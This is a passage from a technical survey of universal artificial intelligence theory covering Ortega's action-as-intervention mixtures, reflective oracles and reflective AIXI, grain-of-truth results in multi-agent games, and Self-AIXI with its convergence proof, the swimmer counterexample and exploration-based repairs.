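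The argument depends on the link between copying and reward. Suppose instead that the observation repeats the action and the reward is always 1/2. Every policy is then optimal, so knowing that the agent behaves well does not rule out the harmful sequence. If joint AIXI did produce that sequence, it would lose no reward, but its predictions would be wrong at infinitely many steps.

AIXI needs no such case-by-case argument, because the dominance of $\xi$ holds regardless of the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to invent a separate mixture for environments.

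### Actions as interventions

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, keeps hypotheses that predict both actions and percepts but changes how they gain and lose weight. The agent's own actions count as interventions, meaning choices imposed from outside the hypothesis, and only the percepts count as evidence:

$$w(\nu \mid h) \;\propto\; w_\nu \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

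The action probabilities $\nu(a_k \mid h_{<k})$ do not appear. In the example of the lucky and unlucky universes, both weights stay at 1/2 whichever action the agent considers.

Ortega argues for this rule by considering agents that learn from their own choices. Suppose two hypotheses agree on every percept but assign $\alpha$ probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with equal initial weights, and the agent samples its actions from the mixture's predictions. If its first action is $\alpha$ and it treats that as evidence, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the probability of another $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.82. In the long run the agent becomes almost certain of one of the hypotheses, each with probability 1/2, although the percepts provide no evidence for either, whereas under Ortega's rule the weights stay equal.

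This rule also solves the copy environment problem. A hypothesis that copies correctly gives every percept probability 1, so its weight never falls below its initial value $w$, whatever the agent does. The total error in predicting percepts is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$. Wyeth and Hutter briefly describe a similar mixture over a wider class of joint hypotheses and show that it dominates both $\xi$ and $M_{\mathrm{env}}$.

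But an agent that doesn't treat its own actions as evidence cannot learn from them what it tends to do. Suppose $\pi^*$ acts in $\mu$, and compare the hypothesis that combines $\mu$ with $\pi^*$ to one that combines $\mu$ with some other policy. Both predict percepts identically, so their relative weights never change under Ortega's rule. The mixture may keep predicting the wrong future actions, and the expected return based on those predictions need not approach the optimal value. $V_M$ converges to $V^*_\mu$ only because actions are treated as evidence.

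Ortega's agent learns how to behave from demonstrations contained in its percepts. At certain points a coin flip decides whether the world shows the next action or the agent has to supply it. The agent samples its action from the mixture's predictions. Ortega compares it with the action that the world would have shown at that point, and proves that the expected total divergence between the two distributions is at most

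$$r \,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $r$ is an upper bound on the odds that the agent has to act. If the agent fills a fifth of the slots, $r = 1/4$. For a world with weight $2^{-40}$ and deterministic demonstrations, the expected number of actions that differ from the demonstrator's is then at most $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.9$ over the infinite future.

The agent learns to imitate at these points whatever policy the world demonstrates, whether optimal or bad, and Ortega claims neither optimal reward nor safety. The coin flip must also be independent of the action the world would show, given what the agent has seen, and the agent must not know the flip's outcome in advance. Otherwise two hypotheses can agree on every demonstration and still prescribe different actions on the agent's turn.

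## Reflective oracles and agents inside their own hypothesis class

To predict its own actions or those of another agent of the same kind, an agent needs a hypothesis that describes the policy behind them. AIXI may have no such hypothesis, because its hypotheses are programs and no program computes its policy. An environment that contains a second AIXI may therefore have no weight in $\xi$. Letting the hypotheses use an oracle for the halting problem doesn't help, because the argument that no program computes AIXI then applies to programs with that oracle.

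Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game come close to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if each maximises expected payoff and gives positive weight to the policies the others actually follow. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing policy alone. To apply the theorem, one needs a class of policies that contains best responses to beliefs about that class. For two decades, researchers knew only small classes with this property.

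In one of them, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The policy $g_t$ cooperates until step $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The policy $g_\infty$ has no deadline. A player who expects the other to follow one of these policies does best to follow one too, cooperating until the other's deadline seems close and then defecting forever. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this fails if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. A patient player who has defected once against tit-for-tat does best to cooperate twice in a row to end the retaliation, but no policy in the enlarged class does so.

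### Machines that can query an oracle about themselves

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to the same oracle. A query names a machine $T$ that flips coins and outputs a bit, an input $x$, and a fraction $p$. It stands for the question "does $T$ output 1 on input $x$ with probability above $p$?" The oracle is reflective if its answers satisfy

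$$P(T(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{answer } 1, \qquad P(T(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{answer } 0,$$

where $T$ may itself query the oracle. If neither condition applies, the oracle may answer at random, with a fixed probability for each query.

No deterministic oracle can meet these conditions. Since a program can obtain its own description, let $T$ be a machine that queries the oracle on whether $T$ itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $r$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r < 1/2$, this probability is above 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, which contradicts $r < 1/2$. The case $r > 1/2$ fails in the same way, because the oracle must then answer 0 with certainty. At $r = 1/2$, $T$ is exactly at the threshold, where any answer is allowed, so this is the only consistent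 value. With a threshold of 0.7, the only consistent value is $r = 0.3$.

A fixed-point argument shows that a single oracle can be consistent for all machines at once. The oracle's answer probabilities determine how the machines behave, and their behaviour determines which answer probabilities are allowed. The allowed probabilities always form a convex set, since at the threshold they include everything from 0 to 1. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a set of answer probabilities that is consistent with the behaviour it causes. Kakutani's theorem also implies that finite games have Nash equilibria.

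The oracle can also fill in the probability lost when a machine runs forever. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 for $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for $p$ above 0.7. In the original definition, the answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single point $q$ between these limits, and a machine can find $q$ to any accuracy by binary search. It can then output 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. This completes a semimeasure to a measure without lowering any probability. The definition used by Leike and colleagues allows random answers anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, so the search result can be random, and they use its expected value.

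### Choosing an action with one query

Ties can prevent an ordinary program from computing exactly optimal actions. A machine with a reflective oracle does not need to find out whether there is a tie. For two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Leike and colleagues construct a machine $T$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1 + Q^*_\nu(h,\alpha) - Q^*_\nu(h,\beta)\bigr).$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. It takes $\alpha$ if the answer is 1 and $\beta$ if it is 0. For example, if $\alpha$ has value 0.62 and $\beta$ has value 0.58, the probability is 0.52, so the oracle answers 1 with certainty. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are then optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares each one in turn with the best so far.

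$T$ must produce the right probability without determining whether the two values tie. It can approximate the values by cutting the expectimax tree at a finite depth. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1, bit by bit, and improves the approximation until it can determine whether the number lies below the required probability. This takes finitely many steps with probability 1, even in a tie, because a random number almost never equals the probability exactly.

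The resulting policy is exactly optimal but may be stochastic. If a program could compute the oracle's answer probabilities, it could also compute this policy. But the environment built from inseparable sets has no computable optimal policy, so no reflective oracle is computable.

### Why the agent belongs to its own class

The hypothesis class now consists of all environments that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle can compute, including those that the oracle has completed to measures. This class includes all computable measures. The agent can belong to the class only if its mixture does.

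The ordinary mixture $\xi$ fails here because its predictions are quotients of two quantities that a program can only approximate from below. Leike and colleagues instead define a machine that approximates the weighted sum of the hypotheses from below and divides it by the probability that its own completed version gives to the history so far. The oracle supplies this probability to any accuracy. The definition isn't circular, because the denominator involves a shorter history than the numerator. The quotient can be approximated from below, so a machine can sample from it, and the oracle completes the result to a measure $\bar\xi$.

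As before, let $\nu(h)$ stand for the probability of the percepts in $h$ given its actions. Completion never lowers a probability, so for every environment $\mu$ in the class

$$\bar\xi(hae) \;\ge\; \bar\xi(h)\cdot\frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(hae)}{\bar\xi(h)} \;\ge\; w_\mu\,\mu(hae).$$

The completed mixture thus belongs to the class it dominates. A machine with the oracle can compute a policy that is optimal in $\bar\xi$, using one query per comparison, and the agent that follows this policy is reflective AIXI. Any environment that a machine can build from such agents and other oracle machines is also a hypothesis with positive weight. On-policy value convergence therefore holds even when the environment contains agents as powerful as the one making the predictions. Self-AIXI and AIQI, two agents that learn the value of their own policy, can take their hypothesis classes from the same construction.

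### A search that converges to an oracle

The fixed-point theorem proves that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues found a program whose approximations converge to one. It lists all queries in a fixed order. At level $k$, a candidate assigns an answer probability to each of the first $k$ queries, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. A candidate at the next level extends it if no earlier probability changes by more than $2^{-k-1}$.

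The program tests a candidate by running the machines in the first $k$ queries for at most $k$ steps. When a machine queries the oracle, the program uses the candidate's probabilities for the answers 1 and 0, lowered by a small margin for rounding. It stops any machine that makes a query beyond the first $k$. These runs give lower bounds on the machines' true output probabilities. If the bounds already show that an answer should be 1 or 0 and the candidate's answer differs, the program rejects the candidate. It extends candidates that pass and backtracks when no extension passes.

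For example, at a low level, the program might assign the answer 1 to the machine that outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, because the machine can't finish in $k$ steps. At a later level, the machine finishes and outputs 0 with probability close to 1. The oracle should have answered 0, so the program has to backtrack. Once $k$ is large enough for the machine to finish, only the answer probability 1/2 passes the test.

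The program backtracks to each level only finitely often, since each level has finitely many candidates. It also never runs out of candidates, because reflective oracles exist and rounding the answers of one gives a candidate that passes at every level. The search therefore settles on an infinite sequence of candidates, which converges to a reflective oracle.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends this from bits to any finite alphabet. Each query now includes a symbol, and each pair of machine and input has a switching point $q_\alpha$ for every symbol $\alpha$. The switching points must add up to 1, so the search also rejects candidates for which this is no longer possible. In games, a single oracle has to complete the distributions of actions and percepts separately, so the paper gives the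 symbols types. Separate oracles for each type would not work, because they would have to answer questions about one another consistently.

With a limit computable oracle, reflective AIXI is limit computable. A program can run the agent with the current candidate in place of the oracle, and the action probabilities converge. The resulting policy is exactly optimal in $\bar\xi$. For an exactly optimal AIXI, the upper bound is $\Delta^0_3$, and some universal mixtures have no exactly optimal limit computable policy. The reflective agent does better because it plans in a measure that the oracle can evaluate with known error, and because it can leave ties unresolved. As with limit computable versions of AIXI, the program's current action probabilities are not guaranteed to be close to their limits.

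The search also shows that a reflective oracle is weaker than an oracle for the halting problem. Suppose a machine with a reflective oracle could decide halting with an error probability below 1/2 for every program. A query about that machine at threshold 1/2 would then always return the correct answer. A second machine could use these answers to calculate the limit computable oracle's answer to a query about the second machine itself, and output the opposite. Its output would be certain, so randomising the oracle's answer would not avoid the contradiction.

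### Games against equally powerful agents

In a multiplayer game, each player chooses an action at every step and then receives its own percept, which may not show what the others did. For any one player, the rules of the game and the other players' policies together form a single environment. If machines with the oracle compute the rules and those policies, this environment is in the hypothesis class.

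Leike and colleagues use this to show that every computable game has policies that are optimal against one another. The proofs are in Leike's thesis. Each policy can depend on all the others without causing an endless regress, because each player's program can contain a description of all the players' programs and query the oracle about them instead of simulating them. The resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium and remain optimal after histories that the players never reach. For a suitable oracle, they are also limit computable.

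These players know one another's policies, but Wyeth and colleagues also study players who know the rules of a repeated game and have to learn how the others play. They construct a mixture $\zeta$ over all policies that machines with the oracle can compute, and show that $\zeta$ is itself such a policy. If every player uses $\zeta$ as its belief about each of the others, the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer hold, and play comes close to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues claimed this convergence in 2016 but, as Wyeth and colleagues point out, did not construct the policy class or prove the result. Wyeth and colleagues also show that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper required.

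This convergence can require players to choose at random, as in matching pennies. Each player chooses a side of a coin. The first receives reward 1 if the sides match, and the second receives reward 1 if they differ. If the players care almost only about the current round, in equilibrium each chooses either side with probability close to 1/2. But a player who maximises expected reward chooses at random only if both sides have exactly the same value, and there is no obvious reason why learned beliefs should produce an exact tie.

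Dean Foster and Peyton Young turned this into an impossibility theorem in 2001. If small random real numbers are added to the payoffs, exact ties have probability 0, so the players do not randomise and fail to learn to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real payoffs. The oracle also determines how to complete machines that never halt, and these completions affect the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. This removes the contradiction between the theorems but makes the players' randomness depend on a very precise choice of oracle.

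John Nachbar's impossibility results rest on a different assumption, that for every stochastic policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the stochastic policy gives more than some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this because it contains a policy that, at step $t$, does the opposite of what the $t$-th machine on a list would do. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, and at the corresponding step it takes an action to which this policy gives zero probability.

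If the players do not know the rules of the game either, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players with dogmatic priors play matching pennies. The first repeats $\alpha\alpha\beta$ and the second always plays $\alpha$, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds, respectively. Each could win every round by changing its policy, but each believes that any change probably leads to reward 0 forever. Their predictions on the actual history are accurate, but they never reach an equilibrium.

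Thompson sampling avoids this because it keeps testing alternatives. If all players use it over the reflective class, the probability that a given player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1. This holds for every computable game, even if the players don't initially know that other players exist. The guarantee covers only the histories that occur, since the players may never learn what would have happened after other actions. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a machine with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling if the prior weights add up to 1 and are computable to any accuracy. The usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ don't meet this condition, and an agent whose weights add up to less than 1 may fail to draw an environment.

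### Joint and separate beliefs

An agent that applies Solomonoff induction to its actions and percepts together may fail to learn even the copy environment, but a reflective oracle removes this problem. Let $\rho$ be the mixture over all joint histories that machines with the oracle can generate, again completed to a measure. Wyeth compares $\rho$ with separate mixtures $\zeta$ over policies and $\bar\xi$ over environments.

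A machine can generate a history by taking the actions from $\zeta$ and the percepts from $\bar\xi$. This machine is one of the hypotheses in $\rho$, with some weight $c > 0$. Conversely, one can split $\rho$ into its action predictions $\rho_{\mathrm{act}}$ and its percept predictions $\rho_{\mathrm{env}}$. A machine with the oracle can compute both, so the first is a policy with some weight $\omega > 0$ in $\zeta$ and the second an environment with some weight $w > 0$ in $\bar\xi$. Hence, for every history,

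$$c\,\zeta\,\bar\xi \;\le\; \rho \;=\; \rho_{\mathrm{act}}\,\rho_{\mathrm{env}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\omega w}\,\zeta\,\bar\xi.$$

The joint belief and the product of the separate beliefs therefore agree up to a constant factor. Without the oracle, the second half of the argument fails because the conditional predictions of $M$ may not belong to the original hypothesis class.

Wyeth stops at this comparison, but one can also draw a conclusion about percepts alone. Dividing the first inequality by $\rho_{\mathrm{act}}$, and using the fact that $\zeta \ge \omega\,\rho_{\mathrm{act}}$, gives

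$$\rho_{\mathrm{env}} \;\ge\; c\,\omega\,\bar\xi.$$

This holds whatever actions the agent takes, including those to which $\rho$ assigns very low probability, so no sequence of actions can stop the joint belief from learning the copy environment. If $c$ and $\omega$ are both $2^{-20}$, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error in predicting percepts increases by $40 \ln 2 \approx 27.7$.

An agent that maximises expected reward under $\rho$ is also computable with the oracle, again by letting the oracle break ties. If the true environment is in the class, the agent's policy and that environment therefore together form a hypothesis with positive weight.

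A constant factor can still matter for decisions. Under $\rho$, an agent may start by believing that its choice of action is evidence about its luck, as in the earlier example of the lucky and unlucky universes. Wyeth describes the difference between starting with a joint belief and starting with separate beliefs as essentially a matter of inductive bias. An agent that starts with either can learn whether it is part of its environment.

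### Agents that treat their choices as evidence about others

Meulemans and colleagues want agents to start with the joint belief because agents often resemble one another, for example as copies of the same program, so an agent's own choice can help it predict the others. A Solomonoff prior favours such resemblance because describing two copies of a 1,000-bit policy takes about 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated policies of that length takes about 2,000.

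The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows the effect on behaviour. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's action as independent of its own always expects more from defecting. An agent that instead believes the other will make the same choice with probability $q$ expects $0.6q$ from cooperating and $0.2q + (1-q)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above $5/7 \approx 0.71$.

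Meulemans and colleagues introduce the subjective embedded equilibrium for such agents, in which each agent's policy is a best response under its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. They prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate equilibria of this kind. Mutual cooperation in the single-round prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium depends on subjective beliefs that may never be tested, since an agent that always cooperates never observes what its copy would do if it defected.

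They guarantee the grain of truth with an alternative to the reflective oracle. Their oracle answers questions about the universal mixture $\rho$ itself, such as whether the next bit is 1 with probability above $p$. Like a reflective oracle, it may answer at random if the probability equals $p$. They prove that such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable prior. It does not complete the mixture to a measure, so the predictions don't depend on an arbitrary choice about non-halting machines.

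The existence proof requires that, before outputting each bit, a machine set a limit on its number of queries without consulting the oracle. An agent in this framework can therefore plan optimally only for a fixed number of steps $k$, whereas a reflective oracle allows optimal planning over an infinite horizon. Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of the two oracles to future work.

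### Unlimited computation and the choice of oracle

Reflective AIXI can reason about agents as powerful as itself only because it, like them, is far beyond any real computer. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain how an agent with limited computing power should think, since an agent with unlimited power does not need a calculator or a scratchpad. A reflective oracle removes the regress that arises when agents predict one another, but it does not provide a way to make those predictions in a given amount of time.

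All players must also share the same oracle, and different oracles can lead to different outcomes. Suppose two players receive reward 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Each asks the oracle whether the other will choose $\alpha$ with probability above 1/2, and chooses $\alpha$ if the answer is 1. Three sets of answers are consistent: both players choose $\alpha$, both choose $\beta$, or each chooses $\alpha$ with probability 1/2. The players earn 1 in the first two cases and an average of 1/2 in the third. The definition of a reflective oracle does not favour the better outcomes. Wyeth suggests choosing a "cooperative" oracle for games between copies of an agent, but has not studied how to do this.

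Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle. They consider the assumption more reasonable for a single agent that models both itself and its environment, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The choice of oracle also affects which hypotheses are in the agent's class. Any measure, however uncomputable, becomes computable with some reflective oracle, because an oracle can complete a non-halting machine in any way. Every computable measure is in the class whichever oracle is chosen, but it is not known whether this holds for any other measure.

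## Agents that learn the value of their own policy

AIXI searches through the possible futures before every action. Catt and colleagues replaced most of this search with learning, inspired by game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which train a network to predict the moves that their own search will choose. Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. It estimates how much reward each action will bring if its later actions match its predictions, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

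### One mixture for the world and one for the agent

Self-AIXI has two separate beliefs. The mixture $\xi$ predicts percepts, as in AIXI. A second mixture $\zeta$ predicts the agent's actions by averaging over a class $\mathcal{P}$ of policies:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

The weight $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ of a policy rises when the agent takes an action that the policy made likely. The agent then follows

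$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a).$$

With geometric discounting, which we assume from here on, the difference from AIXI is in how the two agents evaluate the next step:

$$Q^*_\xi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*_\xi(h',a')\bigr], \qquad Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \zeta(a' \mid h')\,Q^\zeta_\xi(h',a')\Bigr],$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later. AIXI maximises at every future step. Self-AIXI maximises once and predicts the rest.

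Suppose action $\alpha$ always gives reward 1 and action $\beta$ always gives 0, and the agent knows this. Initially, $\zeta$ assigns each action probability 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent estimates $0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.55$ for $\alpha$ and 0.45 for $\beta$, so it takes $\alpha$. As it keeps taking $\alpha$, the weights shift towards policies that take $\alpha$, and its estimate for $\alpha$ rises towards 1. Each action improves slightly on the behaviour that $\zeta$ predicts, and updating on that action moves the predictions towards the improved behaviour.

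It matters later whether the agent, when considering an action, first updates $\omega$ as if it had taken that action. Wyeth points out that Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about this, and he takes updating to be what they intended. We follow him, so a policy that would never take an action does not contribute to the estimate for that action.

### The convergence claim and its proof

Catt and colleagues claim that Self-AIXI becomes as good as AIXI by AIXI's own standard:

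$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\bigr] \to 0,$$

where the expectation is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces, either in $\xi$ or in any environment that $\xi$ contains. They make two assumptions. The policy $\pi_S$ must belong to the class $\mathcal{P}$ with positive weight, and it must be "sensible off-policy", a condition on what happens after actions the agent does not take.

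The proof starts from the fact that $\zeta$ dominates $\pi_S$, because $\pi_S$ has positive weight in $\zeta$. The agent's predictions of its own future behaviour therefore converge to the truth, in the sense that the total variation distance $D(h)$ between $\xi^{\pi_S}$ and $\xi^\zeta$, given the history $h$, tends to 0.

Next, Catt and colleagues bound how much the agent could gain over $\zeta$ by choosing one action well. To do so, they equate the value of the agent's policy with the best one-step action value:

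$$V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h) = \max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a).$$

This is wrong in general. The left side is the value of following $\pi_S$ forever, while the right side is the value of following it for one step and $\zeta$ afterwards. In the example with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the left side is 1 from the start and the right side is about 0.55.

The step is easy to repair, because the proof needs only an inequality. At every history, the agent's choice followed by $\zeta$ is at least as good as $\zeta$ alone. Making such an improvement at every later step as well cannot lower the value, so

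$$V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h) \;\ge\; \max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) \;\ge\; V^\zeta_\xi(h).$$

The outer two values differ by at most $D(h)$, so the one-step gap $\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) - V^\zeta_\xi(h)$ tends to 0, as Catt and colleagues require.

A small one-step gap does not imply a nearly optimal policy, since a better plan may require several changes at once. This is where the off-policy condition enters. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the amount by which a policy's value falls short of $V^*_\xi(h)$. The condition is that, from some step onward,

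$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Bigr] \;\le\; (1+c)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(h')\bigr] \qquad \text{for some } c \text{ with } 1+c < 1/\gamma,$$

where $h'$ is the agent's own history one step later. In words, the expected shortfall after the worst possible action may be only slightly larger than the expected shortfall after the agent's own action. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor $1+c$ must be below 1.11. If the expected one-step gap is below $\beta$, the expected total shortfall is then below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+c))$. With $c = 0.05$, this is about $18\beta$. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments.

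The condition is stated for $\pi_S$, but the argument bounds the one-step gap of $\zeta$, so it needs the condition for the shortfall of $\zeta$.

The result would also not show that Self-AIXI is better than AIXI, because it compares values under $\xi$. To compare the agents' true values in $\mu$, Catt and colleagues add another off-policy assumption. On the histories Self-AIXI produces, $\xi$ must learn to predict what would happen if AIXI took over.

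### Putting the agent in its own class

To ensure that $\mathcal{P}$ contains $\pi_S$, Catt and colleagues suggest adding the policy to the class with some weight. This looks circular, because the addition changes $\zeta$, which might in turn change $\pi_S$.

For a deterministic agent, the suggestion works if the original $\zeta$ gives every action a positive probability. Adding $\pi_S$ does not change the estimate for an action that $\pi_S$ would not take, because taking that action would rule out $\pi_S$. The estimate for the action that $\pi_S$ does take becomes an average of the old estimate and the value of $\pi_S$, which is at least as high as the old estimate. That action therefore still has the highest estimate, so the agent's policy does not change.

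The resulting class contains the policy for one choice of weights and little else of interest. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to obtain a much richer class, and with it they construct a Self-AIXI whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. This construction settles the first assumption but not the second.

### A swimmer that does not trust itself

Wyeth objects that the off-policy condition is hard to interpret and essentially assumes the conclusion. He illustrates this with an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It can easily swim there, but once in the water it could also let itself drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but if the agent is not sure that it would swim, it may never jump in and so never find out whether it would.

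We can turn this into a counterexample with numbers. Ashore, every step brings reward 1/2, including the step on which the agent jumps. In the water, swimming brings reward 1 forever and sinking brings 0 forever. The agent knows all this. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying ashore forever has value 0.5, and jumping and swimming has value $0.1 \cdot 0.5 + 0.9 \cdot 1 = 0.95$. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain two policies:

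- The cautious policy always stays ashore, but would swim if it were in the water.
- The reckless policy jumps with probability 0.01 at each step and then sinks.

When the agent considers jumping, it rules out the cautious policy, which never jumps. Only the reckless policy remains, so the agent expects to sink and estimates the value of jumping at 0.05. It estimates at least 0.46 for staying, so it stays. If it were in the water, it would see that swimming is better than sinking and would swim. Self-AIXI behaves exactly like the cautious policy, which is in its policy class. Its predictions of its own actions become increasingly accurate, but its value always remains 0.45 below the optimum. AIXI would jump at the first step because it assumes that it will choose the best action later.

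Catt and colleagues apply the off-policy condition to $\pi_S$, and in that form it holds here. The shortfall of $\pi_S$ is 0.45 ashore and 0 in the water, so no action increases it. Their theorem, read literally, is therefore false. The shortfall of $\zeta$, however, is about 0.45 ashore and 1 in the water, where $\zeta$ predicts that the agent will sink. The ratio is about 2.2, twice what the condition allows. To satisfy the condition for $\zeta$, the agent would have to know that it would swim, although it has never jumped.

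The failure does not depend on how the agent updates its weights. If the agent did not update on the action it is considering, the cautious policy would still count when it evaluates jumping, and the agent would come to expect that it would swim. But we can add a third policy that also stays ashore but would sink in the water, and give it twice the weight of the cautious one. Time ashore cannot distinguish these two policies. The agent then gives itself at most a 1/3 chance of swimming, values jumping at no more than $0.05 + 0.9/3 = 0.35$, and stays ashore.

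Wyeth wants the agent to allow for the possibility that it will not control its later actions, which is why he does not simply have it plan further ahead. In his example, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI keeps returning to such a room because it always plans to behave properly next time. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn to stay out. Ideally, the agent would learn when to trust itself to act as planned.

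### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent that does trust itself acts well. His agent uses one joint belief $\rho$ about actions and percepts, with a reflective oracle, and also maximises only over the next action. Meulemans and colleagues study one-step planners with joint beliefs too. Wyeth's proposed theorem assumes that the true environment $\mu$ is deterministic. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there should be a $\delta > 0$ such that

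$$\rho \ge (1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_S \text{ is } \varepsilon\text{-optimal in } \mu \text{ from the outset.}$$

In other words, an agent that is almost certain of its environment and of its own decision rule should act almost optimally. The idea is plausible because it holds when $\delta = 0$ and the agent also knows the consequences of actions it will not take. Its policy then chooses the best action at every history, given its own later choices, and is therefore optimal.

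The theorem was also meant to cover later histories. Percepts from a deterministic environment never count against $\mu$, but the agent's random choices between tied actions can count against the hypothesis $\mu^{\pi_S}$. Wyeth therefore also assumed that only one action is best at each step.

Wyeth has since marked the theorem as currently broken and does not think it is true as stated. The proof depends on a lemma that the agent does not greatly underestimate any action. To prove the lemma, he writes the value of $\pi_S$ as a series of maxima over later actions. This would be correct if the agent estimated every action's value correctly, but its estimates for actions it does not take may be too low.

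The swimmer example supports his doubt. Let $\rho$ give weight $1-\delta$ to the cautious policy acting in the true environment and $\delta$ to the reckless one. Only the reckless policy ever jumps, so the agent is certain that it would sink after a jump, however small $\delta > 0$ is. It therefore stays ashore, as the cautious policy does, and its value is 0.45 below the optimum. An agent can thus be 99.99% confident in its own policy and still have no confidence in it after an action that the policy never takes.

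A policy of jumping at once and swimming is also consistent. Suppose the agent has this policy, and $\rho$ gives it a weight of 0.99 and the reckless policy 0.01. A jump is strong evidence for the agent's own policy, so conditional on jumping, the agent is 99.99% sure that it will swim. It estimates a value of about 0.95 for jumping and jumps. The agent therefore has reason to trust itself to swim only if its policy is to jump. Wyeth suggests that "cooperative" oracles might repair the theorem, and a suitable oracle would have to select the solution in which the agent jumps.

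### Exploration as a repair

Kim and Lee avoid the problem by making the agent take every action occasionally. With a fixed exploration rate $\tau$, their version of Self-AIXI follows

$$\pi(a \mid h) = (1-\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*] + \frac{\tau}{|\mathcal{A}|}, \qquad a^* \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a').$$

With probability $1-\tau$, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it chooses uniformly among all actions. The policy class must still contain the agent's own policy. We can no longer just add this policy to the class, because it is never ruled out and so changes the estimate for every action. Reflective oracles again provide a suitable class.

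Suppose that $\tau = 0.001$ in the swimmer example and that the agent's own policy and the reckless one start with equal weights. As long as the agent prefers to stay, it jumps by chance with probability 0.0005 at each step. The reckless policy jumps 20 times as often, so at first a jump would be evidence for recklessness. But every step ashore lowers the weight of the reckless policy relative to the agent's own by almost 1%. If the agent is still ashore after 1,000 steps, the odds after a jump would be about 700 to 1 that it is following its own policy and will almost certainly swim. It then values jumping at about 0.948 and waiting one more step at no more than 0.905, so it jumps.

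The general proof compares the agent's estimates with the true action values $Q^\pi_\mu$ of its own policy. Let $\beta$ be a bound on the total variation distance between $\xi^\zeta$ and $\mu^\pi$ after the history so far. Because $\xi$ contains $\mu$ and $\zeta$ contains $\pi$, this distance tends to 0. Now let some other deterministic policy $\pi'$ choose the actions for the next $l$ steps, and consider the agent's estimates at the end. The agent itself would have taken these $l$ actions, and any given next one, with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^{l+1}$. Its estimates along this unfamiliar path therefore cannot be too far off:

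$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Bigl[\sum_a \bigl|Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t+l},a) - Q^\pi_\mu(h_{<t+l},a)\bigr| \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\Bigr] \;<\; 2\beta\left(\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\tau}\right)^{l+1}.$$

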